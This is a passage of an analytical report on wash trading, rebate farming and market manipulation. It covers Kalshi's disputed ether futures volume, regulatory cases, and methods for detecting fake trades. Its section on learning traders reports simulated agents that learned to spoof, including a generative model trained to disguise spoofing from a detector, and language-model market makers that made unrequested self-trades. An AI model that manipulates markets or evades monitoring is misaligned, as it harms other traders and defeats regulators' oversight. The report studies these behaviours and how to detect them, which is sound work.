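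According to this account, the maker kept trading at a loss because it had agreed to keep orders on the book, even when it would prefer not to trade, in return for a flat fee from Kalshi. Anyone with faster software can take advantage of this obligation. Kalshi added that exchanges including CME, Cboe and Nasdaq run similar programs. It also said that the flat fee depends on resting liquidity, not volume, and that its fee rebate cannot exceed the fees on a trade. No one could therefore earn money from either payment by trading more.

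This account would also explain the repeated size. If a maker keeps an order of about $5,499 on each side, just above a minimum like the $5,000 in Kalshi's example, a fast taker will fill the entire order. The maker replaces it with another of the same size, and the next taker fills that one too. The trading record then shows repeated trades of the maker's order size, no matter how many takers there are.

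### Volume without wash trades

Such trades could be profitable. Suppose the maker bids $1,999 for ether and offers it at $2,001, a 0.1% spread, the widest allowed in Kalshi's example. The price on larger exchanges rises to $2,003. Before the maker reacts, a taker buys $5,499 worth at $2,001. The maker then moves its quotes to $2,002 and $2,004, and the taker sells at $2,002. The taker makes $1 on each of 2.75 ether, or $2.75 in total, and the maker loses the same amount.

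The fee rebate can determine whether this is profitable. A fee of more than about 0.025% on each trade would turn the taker's gain into a loss. At 0.05%, the two trades would cost $5.50 in fees, twice what the taker had made. A self-clearing member gets the fees back and keeps the whole $2.75, so it can profit from price movements too small to be profitable for anyone who pays the fees.

The two trades add $11,000 to Kalshi's volume and nothing to its open interest. Both sides took a real risk on the price, and neither arranged anything with the other. Thousands of such pairs of trades a day would produce the kind of record that looked suspicious.

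The high ratio of volume to open interest could also come from a firm that profits from momentary price differences. Each position takes one trade to open and another to close, so $539 million of trading corresponds to roughly $270 million of positions opened. If open interest stays near $3.1 million, the average position lasts about 17 minutes, which is very short for an investor but normal for such a firm. The firm would also avoid most funding payments, the regular transfers between buyers and sellers that keep a perpetual contract close to the price of its token. According to Gibson Dunn's *Perpetual Contracts*, exchanges commonly make these transfers every one to eight hours.

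During the Flash Crash, enormous trading volume carried little information. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, nearly half the market's total, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts. They were passing contracts to one another as each tried to get rid of them. Meanwhile, a large investor was selling 75,000 of the same contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, with a program that aimed for 9% of the previous minute's volume. The program therefore sold faster when the other traders passed contracts around faster. It used volume as a proxy for liquidity, but CFTC and SEC staff concluded that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity.

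Volume can be a misleading measure of liquidity in quieter markets too. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, found that trades in contracts on financial and economic events still moved prices a great deal, even though the two exchanges' combined volume since they opened was nearing $100 billion. The finding concerns event contracts, not Kalshi's ether futures, where the paid quotes may well have given customers good prices for small orders.

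### How far the explanation goes

Kalshi's account is coherent and fits the public figures. Wash trading would also fit most of them, so the figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Kalshi's statements about profits and accounts are better evidence, but outsiders have to take them largely on trust.

Consistent profits don't rule out an arrangement. Mitsubishi's wheat trades moved a profit from one accounting period to another without changing its net position, and an owner of two accounts could record a gain in one and a loss in the other. An arrangement between the maker and hundreds of takers is much harder to imagine, provided the takers really are separate. A block on self-trading doesn't prove that they are, as Rosenthal Collins and Polymarket showed, but a regulated exchange should know who its clearing members are.

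The motive for wash trading also looks weak. A maker and a taker with the same owner would together receive the same monthly fee however much they traded, and the rebate would only return their costs. Still, a full rebate makes wash trading free apart from any price risk, so anyone with a separate reason to want volume could produce it cheaply. Kalshi had such a reason, since it was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation near $40 billion, but this is not evidence that it encouraged sham trades. Its clearing arm had announced a further incentive for perpetual futures in August. *Kalshi to offer incentive to deepen perpetual futures liquidity* (Srinivasan, 2026) described the aim as more liquidity and open interest, and positions that close within minutes would do little for open interest.

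At the loss in the example above, about $1.37 per trade, $5 billion of volume would cost the maker about $1.25 million a month. A fee of $100,000 would cover the losses on that volume only if they averaged no more than 11 cents per trade. Kalshi's fee was an illustration, so the mismatch doesn't refute its account. But if that account is right, the real payments were much larger, the takers' profits were much smaller, or the maker was losing a lot of money. Publishing the maker's losses alongside its fee would show which of these is true.

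Researchers could also use public data to test whether fast takers were trading against outdated quotes. If they were, the price of ether on larger exchanges should usually have moved in their favour just before each trade, and Kalshi's quotes should have followed soon after. There would be no particular reason to expect that pattern in wash trades.

If Kalshi is right, the maker met its obligation and customers with small orders could trade at a narrow spread, so the program delivered at least part of what Kalshi paid for. But much of the money may have passed through the maker to the fast traders who took its orders. In effect, they would have been paid per trade by a program that doesn't reward trading. This could happen without anyone cheating, but it would be a poor use of a subsidy and would make volume a poor guide to customer demand.

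### The end of a different program

In a notice dated 28 September, six days after its reply, Kalshi said its Volume Incentive Program would end in October. Despite the timing, the program could not have paid for the disputed ether trades, because it excluded perpetual futures, as BigGo Finance pointed out. It also excluded market makers that had agreements with the exchange, according to Kalshi's help page. The program's end does not show that Kalshi has stopped paying makers for standing quotes.

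There are more ordinary explanations for the timing. The help page had given 1 September as the program's end date. Larsen and colleagues record that CFTC staff had also asked exchanges, in an August advisory, to file changes to existing programs by 14 September. Kalshi was not giving up incentives altogether, since three days before it had submitted a new program of rewards for deposits and trading.

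The Wall Street Journal described the CFTC's examination of the ether trades as a review, not a formal enforcement proceeding. Elisabeth Diana, a Kalshi spokesperson, said on 23 September that the CFTC had not contacted the company about it and that Kalshi did not believe a formal examination had begun. No regulator or court has found wrongdoing by Kalshi, the market maker or the takers.

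## Do trading algorithms find such exploits on their own?

No documented case shows a trading algorithm discovering a payment exploit by itself. In every case where the record identifies who discovered the exploit, it was a person. Software carried out the idea, failed to block it, or played no notable part.

| Case | Who found the exploit | What software did | Did a program learn it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
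| Gu's options rebates | Gu | Routed orders to the exchange with the highest rebate | No | SEC complaint |
| Gelber's fee refund | Martin Lorenzen, a trading manager | Entered matching orders for two traders | No | CFTC settlement |
| Rosenthal Collins, two servers | The house rebate trader | Failed to block his self-trades | No | CFTC settlement |
| Rosenthal Collins, one-contract orders | Two traders, with no proven agreement | Matched the orders as usual | No | CFTC settlement |
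| Rosenthal Collins, packages | Brandon Elsasser | Split his packages and matched the parts | No | CFTC settlement |
| PJM round trips | Houlian Chen | Forecast prices and credits | No | FERC findings |
| City Power | K. Stephen Tsingas, from a competitor's trades | Not described | No | FERC findings |
| LooksRare and X2Y2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Researchers' classifications |
| Polymarket | Unknown | Probably ran large groups of accounts | Unknown | Researchers' classifications |
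| FCoin and Aster | Unknown | Suspected bots | Unknown | Allegations |

Nobody has identified the owners of the crypto accounts, so a learning program could have found some of those exploits. A learning program was hardly necessary, though, because LooksRare published its formula and anyone could work out that a self-trade paid. Some promoters of crypto tokens hire firms to manufacture volume, according to *Outsourced Cryptocurrency Wash Trading* (2024), and the economic meaning of that volume depends on the objective they give the firm.

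The seven cases with a known discoverer are also a biased sample. Regulators built them largely from people's messages, testimony and instructions, but a program that started wash trading on its own would leave only its orders and a record of its profits. Six of the seven date from 2015 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the learning systems that firms use now.

### Self-trades that nobody planned

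Two programs can trade with each other even if nobody has thought of an exploit. The CFTC's 2021 settlement order *In the Matter of Coinbase Inc.* describes two such programs, which the crypto company Coinbase ran on its own exchange, GDAX, between January 2015 and September 2018. One, called Hedger, bought and sold crypto so that Coinbase's separate brokerage business had enough to supply its customers. The other, Replicator, copied other traders' orders from busy order books into quieter ones to make those more liquid.

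Suppose the brokerage's customers have bought ten more bitcoin than they have sold. Hedger places an order on GDAX to buy ten. Replicator has just copied another trader's sell offer into the same order book, and because the book has little activity, that copy is the lowest-priced offer. When Hedger accepts it, Coinbase buys bitcoin from itself. The CFTC found that the programs sometimes traded with each other in this way "despite their independent purposes." Its order does not mention a rebate or specify how much of GDAX's volume came from these trades.

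The CFTC charged Coinbase with recklessly reporting false, misleading or inaccurate information, because Coinbase had passed the two programs' trading volume on to price indexes and data services. It did not charge the company with wash trading over the programs. GDAX's rules disclosed that Coinbase traded there, but not that it used more than one program and account.

The same order describes an employee who deliberately traded with himself. Over six weeks in 2016, he matched his own orders in the newly listed litecoin-bitcoin market to make it look successful. His trades made up between 0.62% and 99% of its daily volume. The CFTC called them wash trades and a manipulative device, and held Coinbase liable as his employer. Coinbase paid $6.5 million to settle both matters without admitting or denying the findings. Customers looking at GDAX's volume could not have told his trades from the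 programs' trades, but his were a different offence because of their purpose.

US stockbrokers have had a specific rule on self-trades since 25 August 2014. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, uses the term only for unintentional trades between a firm's own orders. Its *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) requires firms to have policies reasonably designed to review their trading for patterns of self-trades, and to prevent those patterns, when the orders come from one algorithm or trading desk, or from related ones.

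The rule treats unrelated algorithms more leniently. A large firm may run several strategies with competing aims and deliberately stop them from sharing information before they send orders, so occasional matches between them are expected. But according to the SEC's description of the proposal, FINRA believed that frequent self-trades by unrelated algorithms "may raise a presumption" that the firm intended them. FINRA also said that such trades would generally violate its existing ban on wash sales only if they made up a material percentage of a security's trading.

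Intent is hard to assign in these cases because it may change while the program stays the same. When Coinbase's Hedger and Replicator programs first traded with each other, probably nobody at the company had intended it. If somebody later saw the matches in a report and left both programs running, the next match would be harder to call an accident. Presuming intent when matches are frequent deals with this problem because it relies on what a firm must have noticed, which is easier to establish than what it originally intended.

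Intent is even harder to establish when the trading program learns. Suppose its developer rewards it for profit after fees and rebates, and two of its orders match by accident. If the rebate exceeds the fees, training makes the program more likely to place such orders again. After enough repetitions, it trades with itself all day. Nobody decided to avoid market risk, so the intent that a wash sale requires is missing. The developer chose only the reward, and any culpable decision would probably come later, when somebody saw the results and did nothing.

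A trading system built on a language model can at least give written reasons for its trades, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that such explanations can misstate why the system acted. They are therefore much weaker evidence than Tsingas's messages to his partner.

### What learning traders have learned in simulated markets

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to test whether programs will learn to manipulate markets. This method trains a program to choose the actions that bring the most reward. The results depend heavily on how much of the manipulation the researchers supplied in advance.

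*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) gives its trading algorithm nearly all of the exploit in advance. The market is a small grid, and each square is a different portfolio of two contracts. The trader moves between squares by buying and selling, loses 1 point for most moves, and gains 1 point for reaching a target portfolio. An obstacle blocks one square, representing a contract too thinly traded to buy. The trader can move the obstacle out of the way with a ready-made "manipulative" action, which represents placing a large false order, cancelling it and buying at a better price.

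The researchers calculated the best action in every square. From one square, spoofing reached the target in two moves, whereas an honest trader needed four. When they raised the penalty for manipulative actions to 4.53 points, to represent fines, only honest actions remained optimal. The calculation shows when spoofing is worthwhile if it works as the model assumes, but it cannot show that a program would invent spoofing, because the researchers had included it among the available actions.

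*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes a more demanding test, in a simulated market with a full order book and more than 1,000 other traders. Ten of them predict short-term price movements by comparing the buy and sell orders waiting on the book, so false orders can mislead them. The learning trader can buy at once, place a bid slightly below the current price, cancel or refresh its bids, sell what it holds, or do nothing. Its reward is its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange, with no term that refers to spoofing.

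The trader learned to buy shares, place bids that made demand look stronger, and sell after the book-reading traders had pushed up the price. Its profit varied with the size of those bids:

| Version of the trader | Average daily profit | Spoofing score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Could not place waiting bids or cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 |
| All actions, bids of 1,500 shares | $120,997 | Not given separately |
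| All actions, bids of 2,500 shares | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| All actions, training discouraged suspicious choices | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The spoofing score comes from a detector that Byrd trained on a hand-written spoofing program. The 0.755 is an average over all the bid sizes tested.

The first version is a useful control because it could still trade for profit but couldn't take the actions that spoofing requires. It also couldn't place honest waiting bids, so it doesn't isolate the effect of spoofing completely. The last version kept about a third of the unrestricted trader's profit with a very low score. Either some of the extra profit was legitimate, or this trader found a kind of spoofing that the detector missed.

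Byrd's trader came much closer to discovering an exploit on its own than the trader on the grid did, because it had to combine ordinary actions into a manipulative sequence. But Byrd had already used a hand-written strategy to check that spoofing with those actions was profitable, and had included traders that spoofing would fool. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another experiment, in which a generative model learned to spoof a simulated market and disguise the spoofing as legitimate market making. If this is the experiment that Byrd summarizes, the researchers trained the model against a detector, so disguise was part of its task.

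Other experiments concern moving the price by actually trading. Takanobu Mizuta (2020) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the most successful of many candidate strategies. In a market whose other traders followed trends, the algorithm found a "pump and dump", in which a trader drives up the price by buying and then sells.

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) looked for the same pattern in a market without trend-followers. A trade of size *v* permanently shifts the price there by an amount proportional to *v* raised to the power 0.1. A trade ten times as large moves the price only about 26% further, so many small purchases can raise it cheaply. If a trader makes 20 equal purchases and each raises the price by one step, the average purchase price is 9.5 steps above the start. The trader can then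 sell everything at 20 steps above the start, minus a temporary cost that grows with the size of the sale.

After 500 practice rounds, the learning trader bought small amounts for 20 periods and sold everything in the last. Some of this followed from the set-up. The researchers required the trader to finish with no position, which forced the final sale, and they gave purchases a positive sign in the reward. When they reversed that sign, the trader sold first. The trader did learn how steadily and gently to push the price, but the weakness it exploited was already in the market.

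The strategy also failed to make a statistically significant profit under the most realistic conditions tested, where price volatility was estimated from Microsoft shares. Strategies calculated with full knowledge of the market also failed to do so. The trader earned a small but significant profit only when volatility was less than a fifth of that level.

Learning traders can also cooperate without any agreement. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews work in which informed speculators, trained separately, kept their profits high by reacting less to their information than they would have under competition. In some markets each held back because the others would punish a deviation, while in others they had all learned the same mistake, which persisted even when prices were efficient. These experiments involved no rebates, but they make it plausible that two learning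 programs could start passing a contract back and forth, as two traders at Rosenthal Collins did, though no agreement between them was proven.

### Language models that traded with themselves

Language-model traders have made self-trades that nobody asked for. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) had two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, make a market in a simulator. Once a minute for 12 minutes, the model received the order book and a list of its own open orders, and replied with new orders. It was told to quote both bids and offers while keeping its position within a limit.

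When nothing blocked such trades, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. Adding one sentence about proper conduct to its instructions reduced this to 2 of 30. Haiku traded with itself in 3 of 240 sessions across both sets of instructions. Each time, the model sent an order that crossed one of its own waiting quotes. When the task was only to buy a fixed quantity, neither model traded with itself.

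These self-trades lost money because the simulator charged a fee on every trade and paid no rebate, so they were not rebate farming. They were accidental, like the matches between Hedger and Replicator, except that a single trader was on both sides. They are still relevant to rebate farming because a learning system can only repeat a profitable self-trade after it has made one, and a third of Sonnet's sessions included a self-trade within 12 minutes.

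### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have tested whether a learning algorithm will trade with itself when it can earn a rebate or volume reward by doing so. Two studies include part of such a test.

*Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (Han, 2022) rewarded learning traders with their spread plus a maker rebate on every share they bought or sold, minus a penalty for building up a position. Han tested whether rebates would stop the traders from all keeping their spreads wide, and found that a small rebate could fail to narrow spreads while the fee that funded it made trading more expensive. However, self-trades were impossible because the learning traders could place only waiting orders and every taker was a simulated outsider.

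In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) gave one of their learning traders a bonus proportional to how much it changed its position each hour, as a rough stand-in for wash trading and front-running. The trader learned to move in and out of cryptocurrencies as their short-term volatility changed. But it traded alone at historical prices, with no order book and no second account, so every trade changed its exposure to the market, and it could farm the bonus only by churning.

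The missing experiment would combine Han's rebate with an order book like Byrd's, in which outsiders also trade. The learner would control two accounts, because *High-Frequency Market Manipulation Detection with a Markov-modulated Hawkes process* (2025) points out that extra accounts defeat the usual block on self-trading. It could place or cancel an order at any price from either account, but its actions would not include a ready-made wash trade. Its reward would be the change in the two accounts' combined wealth, including fees and incentive payments.

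The researchers would then change only the payment rule. If the taker's fee is 25 cents per 100 shares, a learner that responds fully to its reward should behave as follows:

| Payment | Result of a 100-share self-trade | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maker rebate of 20 cents | Loses 5 cents | Self-trades only by accident |
| Maker rebate of 30 cents | Gains 5 cents | Self-trades as much as it can |
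| Rebate of 20 cents, plus a bonus at a volume threshold | Loses 5 cents until the bonus arrives | Self-trades when close to the threshold, then stops |
| No rebate, but a pool shared by volume | Loses 25 cents but gains a larger share | Adds volume until the extra share is worth less than 25 cents |

The main test compares the first two rows. Accidents should be about equally common in both, so a large increase at 30 cents would show that the learner had responded to the payment. As a control, the researchers could repeat each condition with trades between the two accounts blocked.

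A simple learner might well fail the threshold test because it would have to make thousands of losing trades before it received anything, and trial and error rarely finds a reward that comes after so many losses. Lorenzen avoided this problem because he could read the terms of the refund. A language model can read them too, but it may also have read about wash trading during training. If it traded with itself after seeing the fee schedule, it might be recalling a known trick. Researchers could test for this with an exploit that depends on an invented feature of the exchange, comparable to the package orders that Elsasser used.

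### From a simulator to a real exchange

A simulation can show that a payment rule and a learning process are enough to produce an exploit without anybody suggesting it, but not how often this happens on real exchanges. The profits in Byrd's simulation depended on how the ten traders who read the order book reacted, and real traders might stop trusting the book after heavy losses. Tsaknaki and colleagues had to assume a price response that a manipulator could exploit.

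Wash trading for a rebate depends much less on assumptions like these. It doesn't require a victim to misread the order book or prices to respond in a particular way. The profit comes from the fee schedule, which a simulator can copy exactly. If an algorithm learned to wash trade in simulation, that would therefore be better evidence about real exchanges than the spoofing experiments are, at least in quiet markets where outsiders seldom interrupt. Surveillance, penalties and the quirks of a real matching engine would still be hard to reproduce, and Elsasser's exploit relied on one such quirk.

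Evidence about deployed traders would have to come from the firms that run them. Nandi and colleagues note that brokers now let software agents place and cancel orders for customers, but Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct even one decision by a language-model trader. For a system that keeps learning while it trades, the most useful records would be its reward function, its orders, and the date of any change in the exchange's payments. At Rosenthal Collins, the two traders' self-trades ended after the exchange withdrew its rebate. If a learning program's self-trades ended after a similar change, and nobody had altered the program or told it about the change, it would most likely have learned to farm the rebate.

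## How fake or reward-driven trades are detected

Regulators can demand a firm's messages, code and testimony, but they first need a reason to suspect the firm, and that reason often comes from its trades. Exchanges can learn more from trades than the public can, because they know which account placed each order. The public may see only the time, price and size of each trade. On a blockchain, anyone can follow an account's whole history without learning who owns it.

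### When the exchange knows the accounts

The simplest control is self-match blocking, in which the exchange's software refuses to match two orders from the same account. EtherDelta, an early decentralized crypto exchange, seems to have had no such block. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Victor and Weintraud, 2021) found 5,501 accounts there that had traded with themselves, for a total of about $65 million. It also found 28,193 self-trades on IDEX, a rival exchange that said it prevented them.

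A trader can get around a block on self-trading by using a second account. An exchange can respond by checking identities and linking accounts that have the same owner, as IDEX began to do in July 2019. Wash trading was lower there afterwards, but traders were also moving to a newer kind of exchange, so it is hard to say how much of the drop the checks caused. Even a perfect list of owners would not show that two different people had agreed to trade with each other. An exchange could limit the number of trades between any two accounts, but Victor and Weintraud point out that this might also stop honest traders in a market with few participants.

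Offsetting trades in different products can get past both checks, as Elsasser's packages did at CME. Prediction markets have many such combinations. Suppose an election has three candidates and a separate contract on each. One trader buys "yes" on all three, and a second takes the other side of each trade by buying "no". Exactly one candidate will win, so the first trader will receive $1 and the second $2. If the three "yes" prices add up to $1, both get back what they paid.

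Neither trader has taken any risk, and neither has to trust the other to settle up later. The accounts have different owners, so a same-owner check finds nothing. Within each contract, the trades look like two people betting against each other, with no sale that reverses a purchase. Sirolly and colleagues note that Polymarket keeps separate order books for contracts linked in this way. To find the scheme, an exchange would have to compare what the linked contracts pay.

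### Tests on trade sizes

An outsider who can't see accounts can still look for odd patterns in trade sizes. Cong and colleagues reasoned that genuine trade sizes follow certain regularities that a program generating fake trades may break. From 29 exchanges, they collected 448 million trades made in four cryptocurrencies between 9 July and 3 November 2019. They used the three exchanges that held New York's licence for crypto businesses as the honest benchmark, and divided the other 26 by web traffic into ten popular exchanges and 16 less popular ones.

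One test compares the first non-zero digit of each trade size with Benford's law, which gives digit *d* a probability of log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), or 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2, and so on down to 4.6% for 9. The law tends to hold for amounts that grow or shrink by percentages. Such an amount must double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends more time starting with a 1. The researchers counted how often each digit appeared and used a chi-squared test to check whether the counts differed from the law by more than chance would explain. The licensed exchanges passed, but a fifth of the popular exchanges and half of the less popular ones failed for at least one currency.

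Another test checks whether trades cluster at round sizes. People like to trade amounts such as 0.02 bitcoin, whereas a program will produce 0.0193 just as readily. The researchers compared the frequency of each round size with that of the most common unrounded size nearby. On one licensed exchange, trades of exactly 0.02 bitcoin made up 16.4% of all trades between 0.015 and 0.025, while the most common unrounded size made up 2.5%. Half of the less popular exchanges had no such peaks in any of the four currencies.

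The remaining test uses the largest 10% of trades. In established markets, the share of trades bigger than *x* falls roughly in proportion to *x*⁻ᵅ, with *α* between 1 and 2. If *α* is 1.5, trades above $100,000 are about 2.8 times as common as trades above $200,000. The researchers estimated *α* for each exchange. It was in the usual range on the licensed exchanges and half of the popular ones, but outside it on three-quarters of the less popular ones.

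Cong and colleagues also used round numbers to estimate how much volume was fake. They used the licensed exchanges to work out how much unrounded trading normally accompanies a given amount of round trading, and treated any excess on other exchanges as wash trading. For a simplified example, suppose licensed exchanges have $70 of unrounded trades for every $30 of round ones. An exchange that reports $30 million of round trades and $270 million of unrounded ones has $200 million more unrounded trading than expected, which is 67% of its volume. With this method, they estimated that wash trading made up 77.5% of reported volume on the unlicensed exchanges.

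The method assumes that honest programs, which also trade in unrounded sizes, do about the same share of the trading on every exchange. If they prefer unlicensed exchanges, 77.5% is too high. Cong and colleagues also estimated wash trading from the first digits of the same trades and got only 16.3%. They regard that as a minimum, because fake trades spread across all nine digits can escape the test. Amiram, Lyandres and Rabetti (2021), in *Competition and Product Quality*, applied different tests to 41 exchanges and estimated 19%. This is probably too low, because they assumed that the cleanest exchange in each market had no fake volume. The tests are good evidence that many unlicensed exchanges had abnormal trading records, but they leave the amount of wash trading very uncertain.

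### What the leaked Mt. Gox records showed

Researchers can rarely check such tests against known wash trades. In 2014, however, the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox collapsed and hackers leaked its internal records, which included an ID for the buyer and seller in every trade. Aloosh and Li (2023), in *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, found that 115,275 trades between June 2011 and May 2013, or 2.1% of the total, had the same ID on both sides. They then ran the tests separately on these trades and on all the others.

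| Test | Same-ID trades | Other trades | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digits | Depart clearly from Benford's law | Fit the law | Works |
| Round sizes | Little or no clustering | Clear clustering | Works after adjustment |
| Largest trades | *α* of 1.58 to 1.88, inside the usual range | *α* of 2.05 to 2.67, outside it | Points the wrong way |

Bitcoin's price ranged from about $1 to $400 in those years, so no single definition of a round trade size worked throughout, and the round-size test had to be adjusted. The test of the largest trades would have classed the self-trades as genuine and the rest as suspicious. That result weakens one of the three tests Cong and colleagues used to judge their exchanges.

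The Mt. Gox labels are imperfect too. A person could register several IDs, so the "other trades" probably include some wash trades. Some of the self-trades may also have been accidents, because the 2,887 IDs that made them belonged to busy traders whose own orders could sometimes have met. On average, only 3.35% of these traders' transactions were with themselves. But accidents are unlikely to explain the days when self-trades reached as much as 60% of the exchange's volume.

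Aloosh and Li also stress that the tests describe groups of trades and can't identify individual trades as fake. A group that contains wash trades can still pass. *NFT Bubbles* (2023) reports that NFT prices followed Benford's law in a sample where another method had identified wash trading. Genuine trades can also fail the tests. If a market maker keeps reposting an order of one unusual size, as Kalshi says happened in its ether futures, the trade sizes would have a very unnatural distribution.

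### Following tokens around a loop

Blockchain records let researchers look for the wash trades themselves. Victor and Weintraud examined 8.9 million trades on IDEX and EtherDelta from 2017 to May 2020. For each token, they drew a network with an arrow from seller to buyer for every trade. They looked for groups of accounts in which you could get from any account to any other by following the arrows, because a token can circulate only within such a group. They kept the groups that recurred at least 100 times.

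Within each group, they searched for sets of trades that left everyone's position unchanged. They took all the trades in an hour, a day or a week and added up what each account had bought and sold. If the positions did not balance to within 1% of the average trade size, they dropped the latest trade and tried again.

Suppose A sells 100 tokens to B, B sells them to C, and C sells 60 and then 40 back to A. Each account has bought 100 and sold 100, so the method flags all four trades. If an outsider buys the last 40 tokens before A can, A has sold 100 but bought back only 60. No set of these trades then leaves every account with equal purchases and sales, so the method flags none of them.

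Victor and Weintraud found $159 million in wash trades, which made up about 4% of all trades on IDEX and 1.3% on EtherDelta. They call this a lower bound because they chose strict settings. Requiring 10 repetitions instead of 100 would have caught more, but might also have flagged short-term traders who happened to buy back from the same partner.

Traders can also complete a loop outside the market. *Beyond the Surface* (2023) criticizes loop methods for following only the traded token, when part of a scheme may consist of ordinary payments between the accounts. Chen and colleagues looked for such payments around NFT sales. In one case, the seller sent the buyer 0.23 ether, slightly more than the price of the NFT, three minutes before the sale. Such a payment is hard to explain innocently. Their rules were strict and flagged only 5,330 of 3.8 million sales.

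### Scoring wallets by their trading partners

The network method that Sirolly and colleagues released in November 2025 looks for wash trading without needing a complete loop of trades. It relies on the fact that a wash trader needs a partner under the same control, while an honest trader seldom cares who is on the other side of a trade.

Each Polymarket wallet, or account, starts with a score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of the wallet's volume that comes from markets where it closed a position at least once. A position counts as closed when the wallet has got rid of at least 99.5% of its largest holding. The algorithm then updates every score repeatedly:

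*new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of trading partners*

The average gives more weight to partners with whom the wallet trades more. On Polymarket, the scores settled after 12 rounds. A small invented example shows why this separates wash traders from market makers, who also close their positions all the time:

| Wallets | Trading partners | Starting score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
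| Two wash traders who always close | Each other | 1 | 1 |
| A market maker who always closes | Customers | 1 | 0.67 |
| Customers who hold until the event | The market maker | 0 | 0.33 |

The researchers then set a cutoff score between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market, choosing the value at which wallets above the cutoff traded least with wallets below it. They flagged a trade only if both wallets scored above the cutoff. If wallets above the cutoff did more than 10% of their trading with wallets below it at every possible cutoff, the researchers flagged nothing in that market.

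The method's weekly estimates rose and fell as already described, peaking near 60% in December 2024. The overall share was nearly 25%, ranging from 45% in sports to 3% in cryptocurrency markets. A uniform cutoff of 0.99 would have lowered the overall share to 18%, and a cutoff of 0.9 would have raised it to 29%.

These percentages count contracts, not dollars, and wash traders often chose contracts that cost a fraction of a cent. The method flagged 98.5% of the 326.5 million contracts traded in a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election, but these contracts sold for only $2.6 million in total.

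To check the method, Sirolly and colleagues examined payments between wallets, which the algorithm had not used. They traced the money behind a ring of 1,028 wallets to a single wallet, which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others. The ring traded $407 million, mostly on sports, and lost $511. The algorithm had flagged 99.9% of its trading, which is strong evidence that it can catch a large, self-contained ring. The check doesn't measure how often the algorithm flags honest traders, because the researchers checked wallets they already suspected.

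They also found that 96% of high-scoring wallets typically closed positions less than one cent from the opening price, compared with 35% of low-scoring wallets. This evidence is weaker than it seems because many suspected wallets traded contracts priced below a cent, where the price had little room to move.

The researchers identified other rings from similar names, payments and trading habits. They compared their network method with a relaxed version of Victor and Weintraud's loop method, which accepted loops that occurred only once. The table shows how much of each ring's internal trading the two methods flagged:

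| Researchers' name for the ring | Wallets | Network method | Loop method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | 109,142 | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| TenChar | 43,011 | 90.9% | 0.1% |
| Fantasy | 514 | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 0.0% | 30.0% |

The network method did much better on the largest rings but missed the monasa ring completely. In one market, that ring's central wallet sold about 12,000 contracts to three partners and bought them back, then repeated this 280 times with new partners. It kept at least 3,000 contracts throughout, so it never closed its position during the trading.

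The method also flagged nothing in Polymarket's three largest markets, all of which concerned the 2024 US presidential election. Chaos Labs, by contrast, estimated that about a third of presidential trading was wash trading. Fortune reports that it looked at high-volume traders' balance of buying and selling and at how little they held compared with how much they traded. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the network method reports zero whenever it can't separate suspicious wallets cleanly from the rest. Neither result establishes how much of that trading was genuine.

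### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if wash trades are rare. Suppose 2% of a million trades are wash trades, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest trades. It catches 18,000 of the 20,000 wash trades but also flags 9,800 of the 980,000 honest ones. About 65% of its flags are right. With the same detector, the result changes a great deal with the amount of wash trading:

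| Wash trades | Caught | Honest trades flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 25% | 225,000 | 7,500 | 97% |

At 2%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand for 95% of the flags to be correct. The false alarms would probably be spread unevenly, because a detector that mistakes a busy market maker for a wash trader may flag thousands of its trades. A few honest firms could therefore account for most of the 9,800. Sirolly and colleagues mention two of the largest traders on Intrade, an earlier prediction market, who closed more than half of their positions within the same second. They were profiting from small price differences, not wash trading.

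None of the studies of crypto exchanges or Polymarket could measure its own false-alarm rate, because doing so requires a set of trades known to be honest. Their estimates are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than whom to punish.

Traders also adapt to avoid detection. The wallets in the Fantasy ring mixed in some ordinary trades and often kept a few contracts when they closed a position. Sometimes two of them held opposite bets until the event, so that one won what the other lost. The network method still caught most of this because its designers had allowed for these tactics. Now that they have published the details, anyone can copy monasa and keep a larger holding. Because traders can adapt, the fall in estimated wash trading in 2025 is hard to interpret. Sirolly and colleagues suggest that Polymarket may have curbed the practice, or that wash traders may have stopped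 closing their positions or trading only with each other.

Reward-driven trading between strangers is harder still to detect, because the trades form no loop or ring. An exchange can look for patterns over time, such as trading that increases just before a bonus threshold and stops just after it. Trading that stops suddenly when the payment ends, as at Rosenthal Collins, is better evidence, but the exchange has to change the payment to get it.

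### Proving intent

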